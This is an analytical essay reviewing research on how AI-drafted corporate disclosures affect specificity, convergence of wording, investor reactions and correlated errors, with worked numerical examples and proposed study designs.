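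Stories written by people alone had an average diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for stories written by the model alone. Readers rated the model's stories more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the people's stories. These results match earlier experiments, such as Doshi and Hauser's in 2024, in which AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. Li and colleagues then gave people a single role and left the rest to the model.

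| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Commented on the drafts | 0.21 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.36 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.40 |

Commenting made almost no difference, because the model seldom acted on the comments. People who wrote the first draft added variety, but the model's later revisions removed much of it. Writing the plan worked better, probably because the model tended to keep the plan's characters and events while changing the words. Li and colleagues used software to classify the changes at each step and found that 44% of the model's changes were paraphrases. People were much more likely than the model was to delete part of a story or turn it into something else.

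A company's equivalent of the plan is a list of facts that the disclosure must contain, written before anyone opens the drafting software. The frozen-food company's finance director could add the lease to that list in a minute. But the same director might read a finished draft about fires and floods and not notice that the lease is missing, because every sentence in the draft is true.

The comparison has limits. Li and colleagues told everyone to be as creative as possible, but companies don't ask this of their lawyers. A cautious lawyer who revises a model's draft might make it more generic. A reviewer at a company can also usually change the text directly, which the people who commented on the stories could not do.

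### What happens the following year

Each disclosure a company files becomes the starting point for its next one, so small losses of detail can add up. Suppose that each year's AI edit removes one in twenty of the specific details in the carried-over text. The loss would be easy to miss in any one year, but if nobody restored the details, about 77% (0.95⁵) of the original ones would remain after five years. New details could make up for some or all of the loss.

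Repeated use can also pull different companies' styles toward a common norm. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out how far in a mathematical model. Each writer has a preferred style r and gives weight λ to the language model's style q, and over time the writer settles at

(1 − λ)r + λq.

Suppose one company uses "could" rather than "may" in 80% of its warnings and another does so in 20%, while the language model uses "could" in 60%. If λ is one half, the companies settle at 70% and 40%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30.

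In these equations, retraining the language model on the companies' new filings doesn't make them converge further, provided that every writer gives the model the same weight. If the developer retrains it equally on both companies' text, the companies settle at 65% and 35%, which moves the midpoint but leaves the gap at 30 points. If each company has its own copy, retrained only on its own text, both return to their original habits. A company that did this would sound less like its competitors, but it might repeat its old reports more closely than before.

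Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, because each gets the full benefit of clear, conventional prose while other people bear part of the harm from lost variety. A lawyer who adds another generic risk to a 10-K is in a similar position. The work is theoretical and has been tested only on simulated data. It also concerns style, so a company could adopt more conventional wording without withholding any facts.

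### The invented forestry company

Experiments with stories and student essays don't show what a model does with an actual disclosure. Ruth Dimes, Charl de Villiers and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this with sustainability reporting, where companies have an obvious temptation to exaggerate. White describes the study in *Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* (2026). Postgraduate students used ChatGPT to write a chief executive's statement to shareholders for an invented forestry company in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand. They were supposed to improve the result with further prompts, but de Villiers says they mostly took the first output. The researchers mixed these statements with three from real companies, and other students rated them without knowing which were which.

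The raters found the ChatGPT statements more credible and were more willing to invest in the company. They were studying accounting and sustainability reporting and had learned about greenwashing, or making a company look more environmentally responsible than it is. The researchers also ran the texts through a greenwashing detection tool, and the ChatGPT statements scored high for greenwashing, especially compared with the real ones.

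Three real statements are very few, and the students may have disliked them for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. White identifies the model only as ChatGPT, and results could differ between versions. The greenwashing scores also have a simpler explanation than a bias in the model. De Villiers notes that the real companies' reports had to admit some of their problems. The invented company had no problems, so ChatGPT had nothing bad to report unless it made something up. A fairer test would give ChatGPT and a human writer the same file describing a chemical spill and check whether each mentions it.

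According to White, statements that the students had edited were no better than unedited ones. But if most students barely edited, this is weak evidence about what a careful editor could do. The journal article, *The Impact of Generative AI on the Perpetuation and Detection of Greenwashing*, more cautiously says that participants did little to mitigate the problem. In Germany, Brune and Hinsberger ran an online experiment with 96 participants (*How Stakeholders Perceive Generative AI in Sustainability Reports*) and found that human post-processing was crucial to how outsiders perceived such reports.

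The ratings in the Auckland experiment are relevant to convergence, even though the experiment didn't measure whether the statements resembled one another. If well-informed readers prefer a smooth, positive text to one that admits problems, a company gains little by restoring the awkward details that a model left out. However, the students had no money at stake, and real investors might be harder to please.

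### Writing for software that reads

Much of a filing's audience is software, which gives companies another reason to write alike. Automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to the summary of the working paper *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The paper found that companies that could expect more of these downloads filed reports that were easier for software to process. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Downloads by people showed no such relationship.

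Reports that software can process easily are good for comparability, but the findings on tone are less reassuring. For a long time, software judged whether a report was positive or negative by counting words from a general dictionary developed at Harvard. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative specifically in finance, and it soon became a standard tool. From then on, companies whose reports were often processed by software used fewer of the words on the new list, but their use of the words on the Harvard list didn't change in the same way. This is fairly convincing evidence that they were adapting their wording to software, because it is hard to see why human readers would have begun to dislike those particular words in 2011.

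Cao and colleagues found that the same companies also began to avoid words that Loughran and McDonald had listed as signs of uncertainty or legal trouble. The published version of their paper adds a similar test based on BERT, a language model available since 2018. The response was stronger among companies that needed outside financing and those with less to fear from lawsuits, as one would expect if they were managing their tone deliberately.

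When companies avoid the same words, their vocabularies become more alike and their warnings can become weaker. Companies started doing this without AI drafting, but language models make it much easier. A drafter can ask a model how negative a paragraph sounds and have it rewritten until the rating improves. Investors' software also increasingly relies on language models, which are less affected when a company replaces "default" with a gentler word, so companies that want a better score may have to change what they emphasize.

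Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argues that companies already write the MD&A this way. In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Bar-Hava describes pressure on them to avoid words that software will flag, match their peers' language, and anticipate how an algorithm might interpret a phrase. ChatGPT and Gemini scored 80 MD&As that 20 large US companies published from 2021 to 2024. They rated how well the text suited machine readers and whether it showed signs of manipulation, such as upbeat language despite poor results. Scores for machine-friendliness rose steadily, and by 2024 more than 60% of the companies scored high on both measures.

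The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 60 percent figure represents only 12 of 20 companies. The machine-friendliness score rewards structured formatting and a consistent, impersonal tone, which a good human editor might also produce for human readers. Bar-Hava treats agreement between the two models as proof that the scores are reliable and disagreement as a useful warning sign, so it is unclear what result could have counted against the method. Cao and colleagues' study is much stronger because it could compare companies' behavior before and after a new word list appeared.

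### When a model adds detail

The same software can make a disclosure more specific. In 2024, de Villiers, Dimes and Molinari argued that AI could make sustainability reporting more efficient and improve its data analysis, although they worried about quality. The University of Auckland's *AI's impact on environmental reporting* (2024) summarizes their paper. Suppose the frozen-food company gives a model its contracts, insurance claims and board minutes, and asks which agreements end within two years and would be hard to replace. The model may well find the lease, even if the person who writes the 10-K has never heard of it.

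A model can also compare the draft with last year's report and list every place, amount and contract that has been dropped, so that someone has to decide whether each omission was deliberate. People are bad at this because most of the text hasn't changed and their attention wanders. A model can also find old statements that are out of date. If last year's report says that the company has "long-term access" to its warehouse, a model given the lease can point out that this is no longer true.

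Drafters can also find omissions by checking which risks in competitors' filings apply to their own company, though those who use the filings as a template will tend to reproduce their subjects. If the company then discloses an omitted risk in detail, its report will cover more of the same topics as its competitors' reports and also be more informative.

Disclosures are therefore most likely to converge without adding information when a drafter supplies a topic but no facts, asks for a general improvement, and passes the result to someone who only comments on it. A company is more likely to gain detail if its staff choose the facts first, connect the model to the records behind them, give it specific instructions, and check that the facts remain in the draft. Access to records is probably the most important of these steps and the least tested. None of the experiments above gave a model a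 company's internal records and compared its draft with one by the company's usual lawyers.

Even a company with all the right arrangements may prefer to be vague, because the people it negotiates with can read its disclosures. The frozen-food company's landlord, for example, can read its 10-K before negotiating the next lease.

The effect also depends on what the company would have published without a model. A large company with experienced staff who know the business could lose a lot of detail. Small, young companies, which seem to use AI drafting the most, may otherwise have relied on a lawyer who adapted another client's risk factors. A model given the company's own lease could easily produce a more specific report than that lawyer would.

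## Do AI-drafted disclosures tell investors less?

Studies conflict on whether AI-drafted disclosures tell investors less. One found that investors responded less strongly to US risk-factor disclosures that contained more AI-drafted text. A second, on earnings calls, found that share prices followed the tone of AI-like text less closely. A third, also on earnings calls, found that market responses were larger and forecasts more accurate when the text was AI-drafted. All three studied listed companies that chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the results could reflect other differences between the companies that did and those that didn't.

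### Shorter risk factors and weaker responses

Redigolo, an accounting researcher at Esade, and Niccolò Marcarini of the Cattolica University of Milan analyzed more than 5 million sentences in US companies' risk factors from 2019 to 2024. They found 38% more AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT's release than before it. According to Esade, risk factors with more AI text were shorter and easier to read on average, but they were also more standardized, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. When companies filed these risk factors, trading volume was lower, prices moved less, and new information reached prices more slowly in the first few minutes.

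The text and the market's response both suggest a loss of information. Redigolo offers two explanations for the weaker reaction. Generic wording may make new facts harder to find, especially on days when dozens of companies file at once. Or investors may have come to expect little from these sections and stopped reading them closely. The second is worse for a company with something specific to report, because few investors would read far enough to find it.

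Redigolo and Marcarini found no clear fall in overall price efficiency, or how fully prices reflect available information. This is not very surprising, because a delay of a few minutes hardly matters to someone who holds shares for years, and Costello and colleagues found that the body of a 10-K contains relatively little new information. Professional investors can also get the missing facts elsewhere. Redigolo worries more about individual investors, who traded more when companies used more AI text and may take a polished document at face value. But small, young companies seem to use AI drafting the most, and individuals may trade their shares more heavily however the 10-K is written.

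Esade's article doesn't give the size of any of the market effects. Lower trading volume could mean a fall of 1% or 20%, and only the larger fall would worry most investors. The readability finding also conflicts with Blankespoor's, which Esade describes elsewhere, that disclosures with AI writing were harder to read. The two studies may have used different readability formulas. Some formulas give more weight to short sentences and others to short words, and a language model can easily write short sentences full of long words.

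An experiment on other corporate text makes it more plausible that disclosures lose information when they lose detail. Researchers who test whether language models can predict share prices sometimes remove names and numbers from the text first, so that the models can't recognize the company and use what they know about later events. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that this made models significantly worse at extracting economic signals, particularly when numbers and references to objects were removed. The loss was greater in texts highly specific to one company. The experiment compared two versions of the same text, so differences between companies can't explain the result. However, the readers were language models, and the researchers removed whole categories of detail, whereas a drafting tool usually removes only some details.

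### Upbeat words that tell investors less

Besides measuring how common AI-like text was in earnings calls, Irons compared how well its tone and the tone of other text matched the returns on the company's shares. In simplified form, the comparison is

return = a + b₁ × (tone of AI-like text) + b₂ × (tone of other text),

and the association was stronger for the other text, so b₂ was larger than b₁. Irons concludes that AI-like text may mute investors' responses to the information in a disclosure.

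One reason to expect this is that an upbeat tone is informative only if companies with bad results tend to avoid it. Suppose half of all companies had a good quarter, and managers who write their own remarks sound upbeat after 80% of good quarters and 30% of bad ones. An investor who hears an upbeat manager should raise their estimate of the chance of a good quarter from 50% to about 73%. If a language model makes the remarks sound upbeat after 95% of good quarters and 85% of bad ones, the estimate should rise only to about 53%. Investors would be right to ignore the tone, and they might learn just as much from the call if it still included the figures.

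The result could also come partly from how detectors work. Managers usually begin a call with a legal warning about forward-looking statements, and the warning is much the same every quarter. A detector may flag the warning because its wording is predictable, and the warning's tone doesn't depend on how the quarter went. Irons found more forward-looking statements in AI-like text, which would fit this explanation, although language models may also write more of them. The increase appeared in prepared remarks but not in answers, which suggests that models wrote some of the flagged text, though not necessarily most of it.

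### The study that found the opposite

The evidence most favorable to AI drafting comes from *More Than Human*, which Mark Chen and Xiaoyu (Joanna) Wang have each presented at seminars. The study uses language models to detect AI-generated text in the prepared remarks in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. In calls with more such text, share prices responded more to the earnings, bid-ask spreads were narrower, and analysts' forecasts were more accurate.

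The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. If dealers will pay $49.90 and charge $50.10, the spread is 20 cents, or 0.4% of the price. Dealers widen it when they fear the person they're trading with knows something they don't. A narrower spread therefore suggests that investors' knowledge has become more equal, and smaller forecast errors suggest that analysts understand the company better.

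*More Than Human* attributes these benefits to denser information rather than easier reading. Redigolo and Marcarini found nearly the opposite, that the text was easier to read but contained less. The benefits were also greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone. That makes sense, because a manager who explains things badly has more to gain from a good editor. Companies that used AI also spent less on investor-relations wages, but their risk of lawsuits was no lower.

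The study found no sign that companies were using AI to mislead investors. The abstract for one of Chen's talks, *超越人类* (2025), adds that managers with stronger incentives to obscure information used AI less. This counts against the suspicion that polished AI prose mostly hides bad news. It also makes the favorable results harder to attribute to AI, since companies with less to hide would probably have had narrower spreads and better forecasts even without it.

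*More Than Human* uses instrumental variables to deal with this problem. An instrument is something that changes how much AI a company uses but affects the market outcome in no other way. For example, a law firm might give all its clients a drafting tool in the same month, for reasons unrelated to any client's results. Researchers can then estimate

effect of AI text = change in outcome due to the instrument / change in AI text due to the instrument.

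If the tool raises the AI share of clients' remarks by 10 percentage points and analysts' errors fall by 0.2% of the share price, each percentage point of AI text is estimated to reduce those errors by 0.02% of the share price.

The calculation goes wrong if the instrument also affects the outcome by another route. Suppose the law firm also persuaded its clients to publish more figures, and this accounted for 0.15 of the 0.2. The true effect of each point of AI text would then be 0.005%, a quarter of the estimate. The error is larger when the instrument affects AI use only weakly, because researchers divide the effect of the other route by a smaller number.

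Chen and Wang do not name their instrumental variables in their abstracts, so the causal claim is hard to assess. Such studies often use how much other companies in the same industry or region use the technology, but that would work poorly here because an industry whose companies adopt AI early may also have analysts who adopt it early. Those analysts' forecasts could improve even if every company still wrote its own remarks.

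### What detectors flagged before ChatGPT

Both large studies include years when almost nobody could have used a language model to write a disclosure. *More Than Human* covers ten years, nearly eight of them before ChatGPT. Any text flagged as AI-like in a call from 2015 is a false positive. Redigolo and Marcarini report a 38% increase, so their method must also have flagged some sentences before November 2022. A few companies may have tried earlier models after 2020, but most of those flags must have been mistakes.

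The size of the increase roughly indicates how many later flags were also mistakes. The table is based on the assumptions that the 38% is the share of sentences flagged, that the detector catches 90% of AI sentences, that its false-alarm rate stayed the same, and that nobody used AI before ChatGPT.

| Flagged before | Flagged after | True AI share after | Later flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
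| 1% | 1.38% | 0.4% | 72% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 71% |
| 10% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 69% |

Whatever the starting level, people would have written about 70% of the sentences flagged after ChatGPT's release. A company with many flagged sentences might then just have lawyers who write formulaically. Investors had good reason to respond weakly to such prose long before 2022, so the association with weaker trading could exist even if AI drafting had no effect.

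Companies also had reasons to develop an AI-like style before they had AI drafting tools. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many automated readers changed their wording to suit software, and that audio software rated their managers' voices as more positive and excited. A detector trained to recognize smooth, positive text might flag this style even when a person wrote the text.

Mistaking human writing for AI text could push the two studies in opposite directions. In risk factors, the human sentences that most resemble AI text are probably boilerplate warnings. In earnings calls, they may be the well-organized remarks of managers who prepare thoroughly. If so, "AI text" would be associated with less information in risk factors and more in earnings calls, and neither result would reflect the use of AI. This is speculation, but researchers could check it with the data they already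 have.

One check is to repeat each analysis using only the years before ChatGPT. Another is to estimate how the association changed:

response = a + b × flagged share + c × (flagged share, after November 2022 only).

Here b measures how investors responded to formulaic human text, and c measures how much the response differed once models wrote some of the flagged text. If investors responded to flagged text the same way in 2021 and 2024, c is zero and the study has found nothing about AI drafting. Instrumental variables should pass the same test, because an instrument that appears to show large benefits from AI-drafted calls in 2017 is measuring something else.

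Even a clear value for c would need careful interpretation, because the style that detectors recognize may have changed, along with much else in the economy. Pandemic-era filings make the comparison harder, because in early 2021 many companies were writing about the same lockdowns and their risk factors contained more news than usual.

### A large reaction can be a bad sign

Redigolo and Marcarini interpret a weaker price reaction as a loss of information, and *More Than Human* counts a stronger one as a gain. Both interpretations are reasonable only if investors knew the same amount beforehand. If a company's results justify a 10% rise in its share price and investors had already worked out enough to push it up by 6%, the announcement moves it by about 4%. If they had worked out only enough to push it up by 3%, the same announcement moves it by about 7%, because they knew less beforehand.

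Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. Jeremy Bertomeu of Washington University in St. Louis and his co-authors studied the ban in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025). Analysts' forecasts became less accurate, bid-ask spreads widened, and investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements. The researchers interpret these changes together as a sign of lower market efficiency. The ban's effects were larger for analysts who had a technical background or whose earlier reports were more consistent with AI use, as one would expect if they had lost a tool they relied on.

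*More Than Human* also found stronger reactions to earnings, but with narrower spreads and smaller forecast errors. The spreads and errors are therefore better evidence that the calls improved than the stronger reactions, which add little on their own. For risk factors, the weaker reaction would be more convincing if researchers also knew whether analysts' views of the companies' risks had become less accurate.

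Reactions to an earnings call can also depend on how a manager speaks. Chicago Booth describes research that linked clear vocal delivery to higher returns, more trading and faster forecast revisions by analysts, sometimes before an official transcript was available. Investors were less likely to trade when they had to work to understand the call. A model that breaks up a manager's long sentences might therefore increase trading without adding any facts to the script. This effect wouldn't extend to risk factors, because no one reads them aloud to investors.

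Another study of calls used ChatGPT only to provide answers for comparison with executives' answers, so its results are not evidence about AI drafting. Yi Cao and Long Chen describe it in *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2025), which CAalley reprinted from *Harvard Business Review*. Yi Cao and co-authors gave ChatGPT the analysts' questions from more than 100,000 call transcripts and compared its answers with those of the chief executives. Alpha Architect calls the measure the Human AI Difference, or HAID, and explains that it compares the meaning of the answers. Share prices and trading tended to move around the call when the answers differed, but investors learned very little when the executive's answer resembled ChatGPT's.

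Cao and Chen conclude that companies shouldn't rely on AI if they want to impress expert investors. The study doesn't test that advice, because executives' answers could resemble ChatGPT's without any of them having used it. An executive with no news, for example, will give a predictable answer. HAID is better understood as a measure of surprise, similar to Costello and colleagues', and it supports the idea that predictable text is uninformative. A company could give a model the details of a lost contract and get an AI-drafted answer that differs greatly from what ChatGPT would have guessed without those details.

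The effects of AI text may also differ between settings, so both large studies could be right. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025) compared investors' own posts on two websites. On Seeking Alpha, where investors publish articles about companies, the tone of AI articles predicted returns, and AI use was associated with narrower spreads and less disagreement. On the Reddit forum WallStreetBets, AI use tended to rise after surges of buying by individuals, and was associated with moods passing from one investor to another. These posts are not disclosures, but the contrast makes it plausible that AI could help managers explain a quarter's results and also make a long list of legal warnings less informative.

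### Companies choose whether to use AI

A company with nothing to report can fairly safely let a language model draft its risk factors. If the same company has just discovered a serious fault in its main product, its executives will probably debate every sentence with their lawyers. Investors could therefore react less to AI-drafted filings because the companies had less to report, even if the AI removed no information.

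AI-drafted filings could move prices less than other filings even if AI changed nothing in them, because companies with serious news might use AI less often. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have serious news, that 10% of those companies and 30% of the rest draft with AI, and that prices move by 5% after a filing with news and 1% after one without. Only 10 of the 280 AI users have news, so the average price movement after their filings is about 1.14%. Among the other 720 companies, 90 have news, and the average is 1.5%. The average reaction to AI-drafted filings is therefore about a quarter weaker.

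Researchers can adjust for company size, industry and past results, but these are poor substitutes for knowing what the company had to report. Comparing each company with itself in earlier years removes the effect of traits that don't change, such as a cautious legal department. But this comparison doesn't help if companies use AI only in years when they have little to report.

AI use may also come with real changes in the business. *AI Employment and Political Risk Disclosures in Earnings Calls* (Ongena, Akyildirim and Ozturk Danisman, 2025) studied 929 listed US companies and found that those with more AI employees were significantly less likely to discuss political risk. One explanation the paper offers is that AI improves risk management, leaving these companies with less to discuss. If such a company also used AI to draft its 10-K, someone comparing the filing with a competitor's could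 easily blame the drafting tool for a missing warning, when the company had left it out because it had reduced the risk.

Keren Bar-Hava's study of 80 MD&As appears to show that the opposite kind of company is attracted to AI-friendly writing. The CLS Blue Sky Blog reports higher scores for signs of manipulation at companies with losses or worsening cash flow. But at least part of that association was built into the score, because one of the signs was upbeat language despite poor financial results, which a company with good results can't show.

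Some evidence from outside the stock market suggests that weak projects benefit from AI writing. According to CAalley, Yi Cao and co-authors used detectors to identify AI-assisted proposals on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. These proposals were more likely to get funding and raised more money, but their creators were less likely to deliver on time. Most of the funding benefit went to start-ups from countries where English is not the main language, so AI may have helped good projects that would previously have lost money because of bad English. The late deliveries could mean that unreliable people were drawn to AI writing, or that it helped them look as reliable as everyone else. In both cases, backers seem less able to judge a creator's reliability from the writing. The effect may be weaker for listed companies, because shareholders have far more legal protection and far more analysts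 to help them than crowdfunding backers do.

### When AI reads the disclosures

Investors and companies got access to ChatGPT on the same day. A change in how markets responded to disclosures after November 2022 could therefore come from investors reading them differently, even if companies wrote exactly as before. How investors read disclosures can also change what companies decide to disclose.

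*Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, by Bertomeu and co-authors, offers a theory of how this could happen. In their model, a manager knows what the company is worth and can either disclose it truthfully or stay silent. Human readers sometimes overlook a disclosure, so when they see none, they can't be sure the manager chose to stay silent. AI readers never overlook a disclosure, but when there isn't one, they mistake unrelated material for news and report a random figure, which investors can't distinguish from a real one.

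This makes silence more attractive to the manager in two ways. The random figure may be better than the true one, which helps the manager hide bad news. Investors also know that any figure from an AI could be false, so they discount real disclosures, and the manager gains less from disclosing.

A numerical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the company is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 million, and human readers miss one disclosure in five. Solving the paper's equation shows that the manager discloses any value above about $31 million if all readers are human. The threshold rises to about $39 million if AI does half the reading, and approaches $50 million, the average value, as AI's share nears 100%.

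At the middle threshold, investors who use AI would price a company that truthfully disclosed $39 million at only about $32 million, to allow for the chance that the figure was false. On average, they would price a silent company at about $38 million. Human readers would price the disclosing company at the full $39 million if they noticed the disclosure, and the silent one at about $31 million. The manager takes both groups into account, and at $39 million does equally well by disclosing or staying silent.

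Bertomeu and co-authors assume in their model that AI invents a figure whenever a company is silent, which they accept is too strong. To check that something like this happens, they asked GPT-3.5 for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 companies, half of which had issued one, and repeated the question 100 times for each company. GPT-3.5 supplied a forecast 61.5% of the time for companies that hadn't issued one, and wrongly reported that there was none 23.3% of the time for companies that had. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and it wasn't given the companies' documents. An analyst who gives a current model the earnings release should see far fewer invented forecasts. In the theory, companies disclose more when AI invents figures less often.

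To test the theory on companies, Bertomeu and co-authors looked at how often managers issued forecasts from the start of 2021 to the end of 2023. Because they had no record of which investors used ChatGPT, they compared companies whose analysts had technical skills or degrees with companies that had no such analysts. Before ChatGPT, the two groups' forecasting followed similar trends. Afterward, forecasts at the companies with technical analysts fell by 19.8% of the average rate, relative to the other group. For example, if companies had been issuing forecasts in 40% of quarters, the rate would fall to about 32%. The decline began a quarter after ChatGPT's release and was greater at companies with foreign operations, where unrelated information is more likely to confuse an AI.

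The comparison depends on a small difference in AI use. In a survey the paper cites, 46% of workers with science and technology degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. Technical analysts may also follow more technology companies, and ChatGPT had just made those companies' prospects harder to forecast. Bertomeu and co-authors acknowledge that they can't rule out such causes without assigning AI to readers at random.

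Other results support their explanation. Companies that stayed silent later had higher earnings than silent companies had before, as the theory predicts if better-off companies had begun to withhold forecasts. Investors processed forecasts from companies with technical analysts faster, but share prices did not contain significantly more information overall. Bertomeu and co-authors suggest that the loss of forecasts may have offset the gain in speed, though they warn that the period was short.

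Analysts also revised their own forecasts less in response to managers' forecasts at these companies. An earnings forecast is mostly a number or a range, so polishing its wording is unlikely to make it much vaguer, and the weaker response more likely comes from the readers. A researcher who saw similarly weak responses to risk factors in 2023 might wrongly attribute them entirely to AI drafting.

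The increase in trading by individuals could also come from their use of AI to read disclosures. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes research on how AI helps investors with few resources interpret complex disclosures. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that access to ChatGPT made individuals' trading more alike and contributed to overreaction. If individuals use ChatGPT mostly to study small companies that professionals ignore, and those companies also use it to draft their disclosures, AI text and retail trading will rise together without one causing the other.

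Managers' forecasts are voluntary, whereas US companies must publish risk factors. The theory may still apply to the details, because a company has some choice about how precisely to describe a risk. If so, some of the loss of specificity that Redigolo and Marcarini observed could be deliberate, and a better drafting tool wouldn't reverse it.

### How to separate the causes

The studies so far infer AI use from the finished text and infer lost information largely from how investors behave. A better study would observe both directly. Researchers could recruit companies about to adopt a drafting tool and randomly assign each to start this year, next year or the year after. Random start dates would prevent companies from adopting the tool only when they had no news. Researchers could see what the model wrote in the software's records, so they wouldn't need an AI-text detector.

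In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie worked with a company that sells AI software to accounting firms, and studied the software's effects by using the fact that it reached different firms at different times. The software classifies and records transactions, so the facts going into it are easy to observe. A study of AI-drafted disclosures would need a similar record of what each company knew.

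Before anyone wrote a word, an independent reviewer would therefore go through the company's contracts, insurance claims, board minutes and other records, and list perhaps 50 facts that could matter to an investor. After the company filed its 10-K, other reviewers who didn't know how it had been drafted would check how many of the facts were there and whether they were correct. The estimate would be

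effect = change at companies that started − change at companies still waiting.

If the companies that started using the tool went from 30 facts to 27, while those still waiting went from 31 to 32, the tool's effect would be a loss of four facts. A new disclosure rule or a change in how investors read would affect both groups. The list would also show whether a company with a short risk factor section had few risks or had left some out. In later years, researchers should keep using companies still waiting as the comparison, because the effect on early users could grow as small losses accumulated.

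The study could be fairly small. If changes in the share of facts disclosed typically varied by 10 percentage points, 100 companies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4 points, or two facts out of 50. Share prices are much noisier. If price reactions varied by 3 percentage points from one filing to another, a study would need about 3,500 companies in each group for the same chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference. It therefore makes sense to count facts first and treat the market's response as additional evidence.

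Some companies would refuse to let outsiders list facts they had chosen not to publish, and those that agreed might have unusually little to hide. The researchers would also hold inside information, so they would have to refrain from trading. Staff might write more carefully because they knew someone was checking, although this should affect both groups.

Companies that have never used AI are becoming harder to find, at least in the UK, where 39% of organizations in the FRC's 2026 survey already used generative AI in their reporting. Researchers could instead randomize how companies use it. One group might give the model only last year's text and this year's figures, while another might add the company's contracts and board minutes. In a simpler version, the company's usual lawyer and the drafting tool would each write the same section from the same records, and reviewers would compare the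 drafts before the company published either.

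## Can shared models produce shared errors?

Correlated errors can hide behind different wording, as in these two invented passages about packaging:

> "New packaging rules take effect in January 2028. We expect to spend $3 million on compliance before then."

> "From the start of 2028, regulators will require recyclable cartons, and our two Ohio plants will need new equipment."

Suppose the rules actually take effect in January 2027. The passages share few words and both contain specific details, so measures of similarity and specificity would not detect the error. An investor who read both might become more confident in the stated date, because two companies appear to confirm it. But if both drafters got the date from the same language model, the second passage adds almost no evidence.

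Filings can share an omission in the same way. If the rules come with a tax on imported cartons and the model's drafts omit it, both companies may fail to warn investors about it.

Law firms' templates could spread mistakes long before language models existed. But a mistake in a template tends to keep its wording, so anyone who finds it once can search other filings for the same sentence. A model may phrase the same mistake differently for every company, so this kind of search could miss it.

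Errors about things outside the company, such as laws, accounting standards and industry statistics, are the most likely to spread, because many companies write about these things and a model may rely on what it learned in training. An invented figure for one company's debt would normally affect only that company's filing. But if a model misreads every company's records in the same way, it can produce a different wrong number for each. For example, accountants put losses in parentheses, and a model that ignored the parentheses would report each company's loss as a profit.

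### Two wrong filings or a hundred

Suppose each of 100 companies has an independent 2% chance of getting the date wrong in its filing. On average, two filings will be wrong, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.4. The chance that more than ten are wrong is below 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that all 100 copy the date from one model, which also has a 2% chance of being wrong. The average is still two, but there is a 98% chance that no filing is wrong and a 2% chance that all 100 are. The standard deviation is 14 wrong filings.

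Most real cases would fall somewhere in between, because companies use different models and some drafters check the date. If each company has the same chance p of an error, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies' errors, then for n companies

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

A correlation of 0 gives 1.4 and a correlation of 1 gives 14. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives 4.6, more than three times the figure for independent errors.

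An investor in one of these companies faces the same 2% risk either way. The difference matters to a fund that owns all 100, because it can no longer count on most of the filings being right. It also matters to anyone who looks for mistakes by comparing filings, since a wrong date doesn't stand out when every company gives it.

Experience is also a poor guide to the danger. With independent errors, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 filings is wrong, so people soon learn to check. If the companies all rely on one model and face one such question a year, there is an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong for ten years. Shared errors are easier to deal with once someone finds one, because everybody then knows what to look for and the developer may be able to correct the model for all its users at once.

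### A checker with the same blind spots

Companies usually check a draft before publishing it. Suppose 2% of the statements in a draft are wrong and the checker misses 10% of the errors. Then 0.2% of the published statements are wrong. If the checker instead relies on the model that wrote the draft and misses 60% of the errors, 1.2% of the published statements are wrong, six times as many.

The 60% is an assumption, but it doesn't require the two models to be nearly identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

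both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Let the drafter's error rate be 2% and the checker's 10%. With no correlation, both are wrong 0.2% of the time. A correlation of about 0.24 is enough to raise this to 1.2%. The checker then misses 10% of errors in general but 60% of the ones that the drafter makes, so a company that tested it on randomly chosen mistakes would be far too confident in it.

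Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72, and measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the written answers of pairs of models. The error rates were much higher than in the example above, so the match with 0.24 is partly luck, but it makes the 60% look less extreme.

### Chiu's argument about the reporting chain

Chiu extends this concern from the company's own checks to everyone in the reporting chain. Few developers can afford to build a leading model, and using a public model is cheaper than commissioning one, so companies, analysts and regulators may all rely on the same few models. If an analyst's software misses a company's mistake, ratings, recommendations and social-media tips may repeat it. The company's shares then stay mispriced until something exposes the error, and the correction may be abrupt because nobody expected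 it. If a whole industry has made the same mistake, many share prices could fall together.

Chiu also gives reasons why this might not happen. People prompt the same model in different ways and for different purposes, much as people worldwide find what they need through a few search engines. A reader with a different model may spot the mistake early. Companies that expect readers' software to catch errors also have a stronger reason to prevent them. But developers try to make their models answer similar questions consistently, which works against the variety that different prompts provide. She doesn't settle which outcome is more likely, and proposes that regulators find out which models companies use and test the dominant ones.

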